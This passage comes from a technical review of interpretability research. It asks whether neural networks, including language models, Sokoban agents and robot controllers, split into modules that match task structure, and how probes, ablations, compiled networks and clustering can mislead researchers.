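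Zhou and colleagues also replaced the activity that represented one intermediate value with activity from another example, and checked whether the network's prediction changed as the hidden function required. For the lowest level of the four-level tree, agreement in the first hidden layer averaged 0.56 in networks with learned wiring, where 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.36 in fully connected networks and 0.59 in networks with the hidden graph built into their wiring. The learned wiring did nearly as well as the correct wiring at this level, but even the correct wiring scored well below 1.

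Two comparisons show that sparse or short connections are not enough. Replacing the learned connections with a fixed random set made the network less accurate on functions with separate parts. In networks trained with a penalty on connection length, probes could read the intermediate values fairly well, but the interventions did not work as well as the probe results would suggest.

### Networks with built-in structure

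In all these experiments, the researchers knew the structure of the task but had to work out what the network had learned. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that avoids this uncertainty by turning a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check any method for explaining the network against the program.

Compiled networks also show that a task doesn't determine a network's parts. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) compiled into networks two programs that check whether the previous symbol is *a* and the current one is *b*. One program checks this directly, while the other computes "the previous symbol is *a*" and "the current symbol is *b*" as separate steps. The two networks agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four symbols. A researcher who used the second program as the reference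 for the task's modules would find modules missing from the first network, even though that network performs the task equally well.

Lžičař used these networks to test whether interventions could identify the correct internal directions. He removed the activity along two directions that the compiler had used for an intermediate step and recorded how the output changed. He then measured how well adjusting the activity along a given pair of directions could reproduce that change on new sequences. The compiler's own pair left essentially no error, as expected, since removing it had produced the change. Pairs taken from other steps left an error of at least 67%, and typical random pairs left about 60%.

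However, the best of 500 random pairs left an error of only 1% to 6%, depending on the step. Someone who searched many candidates without an answer key could easily mistake such a pair for the real mechanism. The proper baseline is therefore the best result from an equally long search among random candidates, not the average random result. The test also failed at the final output, where all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's. When Lžičař allowed each pair of directions to mix freely, the test could no longer identify the compiler's pair at three of the four intermediate steps.

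*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) gives a similar warning about random networks. Its method for finding groups of connected units recovered the designed computations in small networks built by hand to report which quadrant of a plane contains a point. Trained networks had much larger structures, with up to 365 elements compared with at most 23 in the handmade ones. But untrained networks with random weights had structures of comparable size, so a large structure was not evidence of learning.

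Handmade and compiled networks may differ from trained ones in ways that make a method look better or worse than it is. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore offers 86 transformers trained to implement known circuits, 85 of which come from compiled programs. Ablations confirmed that the training had produced the intended circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses ten of these tasks, whose circuits have between 72 and 587 connections. It points out that a list of components doesn't fully describe a circuit, because two circuits can contain the same components but connect them differently. The same is true of clusters, so a high adjusted Rand index doesn't show that information passes between the modules as the task requires.

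### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition is a way to find mechanisms in a network's weights instead of its units. It splits the weights into a sum of components, with the aim that only a few are necessary for any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reports that such a method recovered the expected two-step circuit in a small model built to copy repeated sequences. Goodfire, an interpretability company, notes that these methods can find known mechanisms in toy models even when the mechanisms don't line up with particular neurons, attention heads or layers.

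*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports that an early version of the approach succeeded only under a narrow range of settings. The researcher had to specify how many components each input should need, which is usually unknown outside toy models. The paper's newer method removes this requirement, but it produces small pieces that have to be grouped into complete mechanisms. The correct groups are easy to see in toy models, whereas in other networks a clustering program has to find them.

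Mayner tested this last step with the adjusted Rand index in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. On 20 published toy models, grouping pieces that tended to matter for the same inputs gave an average index of 0.99, while a shuffled control and grouping by effects on the output both scored about 0. But on a separate benchmark of 27 artificial decompositions with known groups, grouping by shared inputs scored at chance and grouping by effects on the output scored 0.36.

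The 0.99 result also depended on giving the program the correct number of groups. When Mayner averaged over a range of other numbers, the advantage over the shuffled control fell to 0.47. So a high score on one set of known mechanisms is weak evidence that the method will work on a network whose mechanisms and their number are unknown.

One way to check a decomposition is to run the network with only the selected components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats accurate reproduction of the network's behaviour as necessary but not sufficient. A decomposition can pass this check and still miss duplicate mechanisms, because these methods are designed to use as few components as possible and may leave out a mechanism if another already does its job. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tested this on a toy model with deliberately redundant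 mechanisms. The decomposition missed many of the components, and their duplicates remained in the part of the weights that it had set aside as unimportant. In the imaginary retina network where two groups of units each work out the complete answer, such a method could find one group and miss the other.

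## What can be said when nobody knows the environment's modules?

Researchers know the modules of a designed task or a compiled program. But a language model learns from text about almost every subject, which has no known set of modules, and an agent may learn in a world that nobody has divided into parts. If that world is described as a factored Markov decision process, its list of variables suggests some modules. Without such a list, researchers have to use a division from another source, and how much they learn from a match with the network depends on the division they choose.

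### Borrowed divisions

The human brain uses partly separate networks of regions for language, formal problems such as arithmetic, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's minds. Treating these domains as task modules for a language model assumes that the division comes from the problems rather than from the biology of brains, and that a written question calls for the same ability in a model as in a person.

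Dataset labels are another common choice. Using them assumes that the classes people have named are also separate problems for the network, which may not be true of classes with similar images. The network is also usually trained on the same labels, so its outputs are already divided into those classes.

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022), which studied convolutional networks trained to recognise both faces and objects. The networks had separated into one sub-network for faces and another for objects, although nothing in their architecture required it. Other visual categories separated too, some more than others. Specialisation by category therefore seems to be a matter of degree, so researchers have to decide how much separation counts as a module.

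Researchers who study agents often use a benchmark's task names in place of known modules, assuming that tasks with different names need different skills. This assumption is risky. For Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks* (2025) describes a grouping that places "window close" near "door open" because both start with a horizontal movement. In models that process images and text, *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) identified the most important 1% of units for each of four tasks, such as captioning an image and reading the text in it. Most of these units were critical for only one task. Among the shared units, however, ablating the group used by all four tasks did not do the most damage. Some combinations of tasks apparently depend on common skills that the task names don't reveal.

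### Four cognitive domains in language models

In the most thorough test of the brain's division, Han and colleagues studied six language models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 8 language tasks, 20 formal tasks (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 physical tasks and 9 social tasks.

Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". To find the units that matter for a task, the researchers ran a model on both versions and gave each unit *i* in its feed-forward layers a score:

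$$a_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the unit's activity just before the answer, and *m* measures how much more likely the model is to give the original answer than the alternative. A unit scores high only if it responds differently to the two questions and that difference affects the answer. For example, many units may respond differently to "key" and "keys" without affecting whether the model continues with "is" or "are". The score estimates the effect of replacing the unit's activity with its activity on the other version of the question, which avoids testing more than a million units one at a time.

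For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of units, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either set. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means two tasks shared roughly 23% of their top units within a domain and roughly 6% across domains. Random sets of this size would share about 0.1% of their units, so the domains are far from completely separate.

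The researchers also had a clustering program divide the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps. The groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

Han and colleagues tested whether the units affect performance by taking the top units for one task and replacing their activity while the model performed a second task. The replacement activity came from the alternative version of the second task's question. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

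| Domain of the ablated units | Other tasks in that domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Over all pairs of tasks, the average fall was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points between domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. It would be 19.1 points if the four domains counted equally. For social reasoning, the difference between the within-domain and between-domain falls was not statistically significant.

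The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. Substituting activity from the alternative question both removes information and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the same units' activity with its average reduced accuracy on other tasks in the domain by only 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language and less than 2 for physical and social reasoning. Accuracy still fell more within domains than across them. The units can therefore steer answers in their own domain, but most of the model's accuracy there doesn't depend on them.

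The separation was also clearest among the most important units. When the researchers kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but this doesn't explain why ablating them damaged other domains so much more than ablating smaller sets did. Each domain seems to have a small set of specialised units, alongside many units that several domains use.

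The units for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, though language also had many in the early layers. Han and colleagues did not measure how strongly the units within a domain connect to each other, so the result is about functional specialisation, not modular wiring. They suggest that separate units prevent different kinds of reasoning from interfering with each other, but did not test this.

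### Could the questions have produced the domains?

Tasks in the same domain often share words and formats, so units that respond to vocabulary could produce similar groups. To check this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by how similar their questions were. The best of four similarity measures, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. A measure based on the words' representations at the input of Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.04.

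Belonging to the same domain also predicted overlap between tasks after accounting for similarity, with all four measures. The effect was much smaller with the sentence measure (0.14 on a standardised scale) than with the others (0.38 to 0.47). Similar meaning therefore explains only part of the pattern.

Another check used the smallest version of GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Its units separated language from everything else, but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The questions and the scoring method alone are therefore not enough to produce all four domains. But GPT-2 failed the reasoning tasks mostly because it ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a question, which left few units for the method to find, since it identifies units that respond to the difference between versions. This check therefore can't show whether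 a model could solve the tasks without separate units for each domain.

### What the parts of an agent's policy follow

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which here is a neural network. Researchers have rarely tested directly whether the parts of a policy trained by reinforcement learning match skills, objects or goals. One detailed study concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

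In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent convolutional network that had learned the game from rewards. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each with one unit for every square of the board, and nobody had assigned the channels roles. The researchers inspected all 96 by hand and found 20 that marked where boxes would move in a particular direction, 10 that did the same for the agent, and 29 that combined directions. Of the other 37, some marked objects or the next move, and 21 had no clear role.

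They then erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps, while still letting those channels respond to the current board. Erasing the 59 channels that represent paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Because the path group is larger, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. This still lowered the share by 41.3%, so group size alone doesn't explain the difference.

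A more specific test changed a channel's activity so that, according to its label, the agent should make a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included cases where it was. An automatic labelling method gave similar results in four more networks.

These channels are divided by both object and direction. A researcher looking for one part per box or per target would have missed this division, because the network uses the same channels for every box. The first test shows that plans are mostly in the path channels but doesn't distinguish boxes from the agent. Erasing only the box channels for one direction, then checking pushes in all four directions, would test the division by object and direction.

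*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* describes another ablation test, on navigation networks that had formed a module for each axis of movement under a penalty on long connections. The researchers disabled one module at a time by setting all its weights and thresholds to −50. The table shows the results for two networks that had to reach the correct one of two keys.

| Penalty | Disabled module | Up or down moves | Left or right moves | Success rate |
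|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | None | 51% | 49% | 94% |
| Strong | Up and down | 2% | 98% | 35% |
| Strong | Left and right | 97% | 3% | 39% |
| Weak | None | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Weak | Up and down | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Weak | Left and right | 72% | 28% | 16% |

The division is cleaner with the strong penalty. But these networks received the objects' positions as separate coordinates for each axis and had separate outputs for each direction, so the division was already present in both the inputs and the outputs. Large negative weights leading to an output can also suppress that action, whatever the module normally computes.

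The success rates don't establish whether the remaining module still works, because an agent that can't move up or down will fail whenever the key is in another row. Replacing one module's activity with its activity from another position would be a better test.

### Modules that researchers build in

In other agents, the modules are part of the design. Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, divided a network into groups before training. One group receives the input, each possible action has its own group, and the agent takes the action whose group becomes most active. A learning rule that keeps activity inside the groups improved performance on a pole-balancing task. This is evidence that modules can help an agent learn, but the researchers built in the match between groups and actions before training.

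Even when a network has built-in modules, training can determine what each one does. *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a robot controller with several sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that chooses between them. One expert moved the gripper at the start of tasks and withdrew it at the end, and another handled alignment, so the experts did not each take one task. A comparison based on task names would have missed these roles. However, the researchers inferred them from when each expert was active rather than from ablation.

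In *Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control*, Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026) built two controllers for a pair of simulated arms. One hand had to follow a moving target while the other held still against pushes. Each controller mainly drove the opposite hand. The networks learned by gradient descent on their errors instead of from rewards. The researchers varied whether each controller had its own training goal and whether each hand always had the same job.

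One score measured how far the units of one controller favoured following and those of the other favoured holding. It was 0.081 when the controllers had separate goals and each hand had a fixed job, and at most 0.035 in the other three conditions. With separate goals but changing jobs, it was almost exactly 0. The intended division of labour emerged only when the two controllers had separate goals and the environment kept pairing each job with the same hand.

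### The risk of circular reasoning

A researcher who chooses the categories first and then searches a network for units that fit them will probably find some. Suppose that none of a layer's 10,000 units distinguishes between two categories, and the researcher accepts any unit that passes a test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. About ten units will pass by luck. Retesting those units on new examples will remove most of them.

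New examples won't remove every misleading match, though. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, showed pictures of faces and 15 other kinds of object to an image network whose weights they had randomly shuffled. They found units that responded selectively to faces, even though the network had never learned to recognise anything. Faces differ from other objects in shape, and a unit with random weights can respond to that difference in new pictures too. Like a successful probe, face units in a trained network therefore mean little without an untrained network for comparison.

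A unit can also fit a category without affecting behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studied features, which are patterns of internal activity, in a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. For each of several concepts, such as "put", a single feature was enough to tell with 100% accuracy which tasks involved the concept. Yet on another set of tasks, ablating a feature chosen for its fit to a concept left the success rate at 93%, while ablating one chosen for its link to the robot's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points.

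Han and colleagues avoided the simplest form of circularity by choosing units separately for each task, without using the domains. They also tested those units on tasks that weren't used to choose them. A stricter test would hold out a whole type of task, for instance by finding formal-reasoning units using only arithmetic and code, then testing them on logic.

Han and colleagues also shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times, and the real labels fitted the overlaps better than chance. But this is a weak standard, because almost any sensible grouping will beat one that mixes arithmetic with emotions. Of the 190 possible pairs of formal tasks, 63 combine two arithmetic tasks, two logic tasks or two code tasks. If those pairs overlapped by 37% and the other 127 by only 3%, formal reasoning would still average about 14%, as it did in the study, without being a single module. They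 report that arithmetic and code do share more units than tasks from different domains, which rules this case out, but shuffling individual labels could not have done so. A better test would keep tasks of the same type together and shuffle whole types between domains.

A harder test is to score alternative divisions of the tasks on the same network. Seven of the physical tasks and three of the social tasks show the model two worked examples before the question. If those ten tasks overlapped more with each other than with the rest of their domains, format would explain the overlap better than domain. One could also compare the four domains with a finer division that separates arithmetic, logic and code. Finer divisions fit more easily, so the comparison should use tasks that were not used to choose the divisions.

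The choice of tasks can also create boundaries. Han and colleagues selected tasks to represent four domains, so few tasks fall between domains. For example, predicting where someone will look for a ball that rolled behind a box while they were away requires both physical and social reasoning. If the set included many such tasks, the units might form a continuum instead of separate groups.

The most convincing remedy is to predict how a network will respond to a new task or to damage. Such effects can be large. In Li and colleagues' controllers, swapping the hands' jobs lowered the success rate by 80 percentage points in networks trained with separate goals and fixed jobs, but by only 1.5 points in those trained with shared goals and changing jobs. Taufeeque and colleagues identified the weights in the Sokoban network that extend a planned path from one square to the next, and reasoned that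 strengthening them would keep longer paths stable. Multiplying those weights by 1.4 allowed an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

Han and colleagues suggest using language models to predict which brain network a new task will engage. This would also address a weakness in their own categories, since many of their 46 tasks have no brain recordings to confirm which domain they belong to. If researchers published the predictions before scanning anyone, a wrong prediction would count against the claim that models and brains divide tasks the same way.
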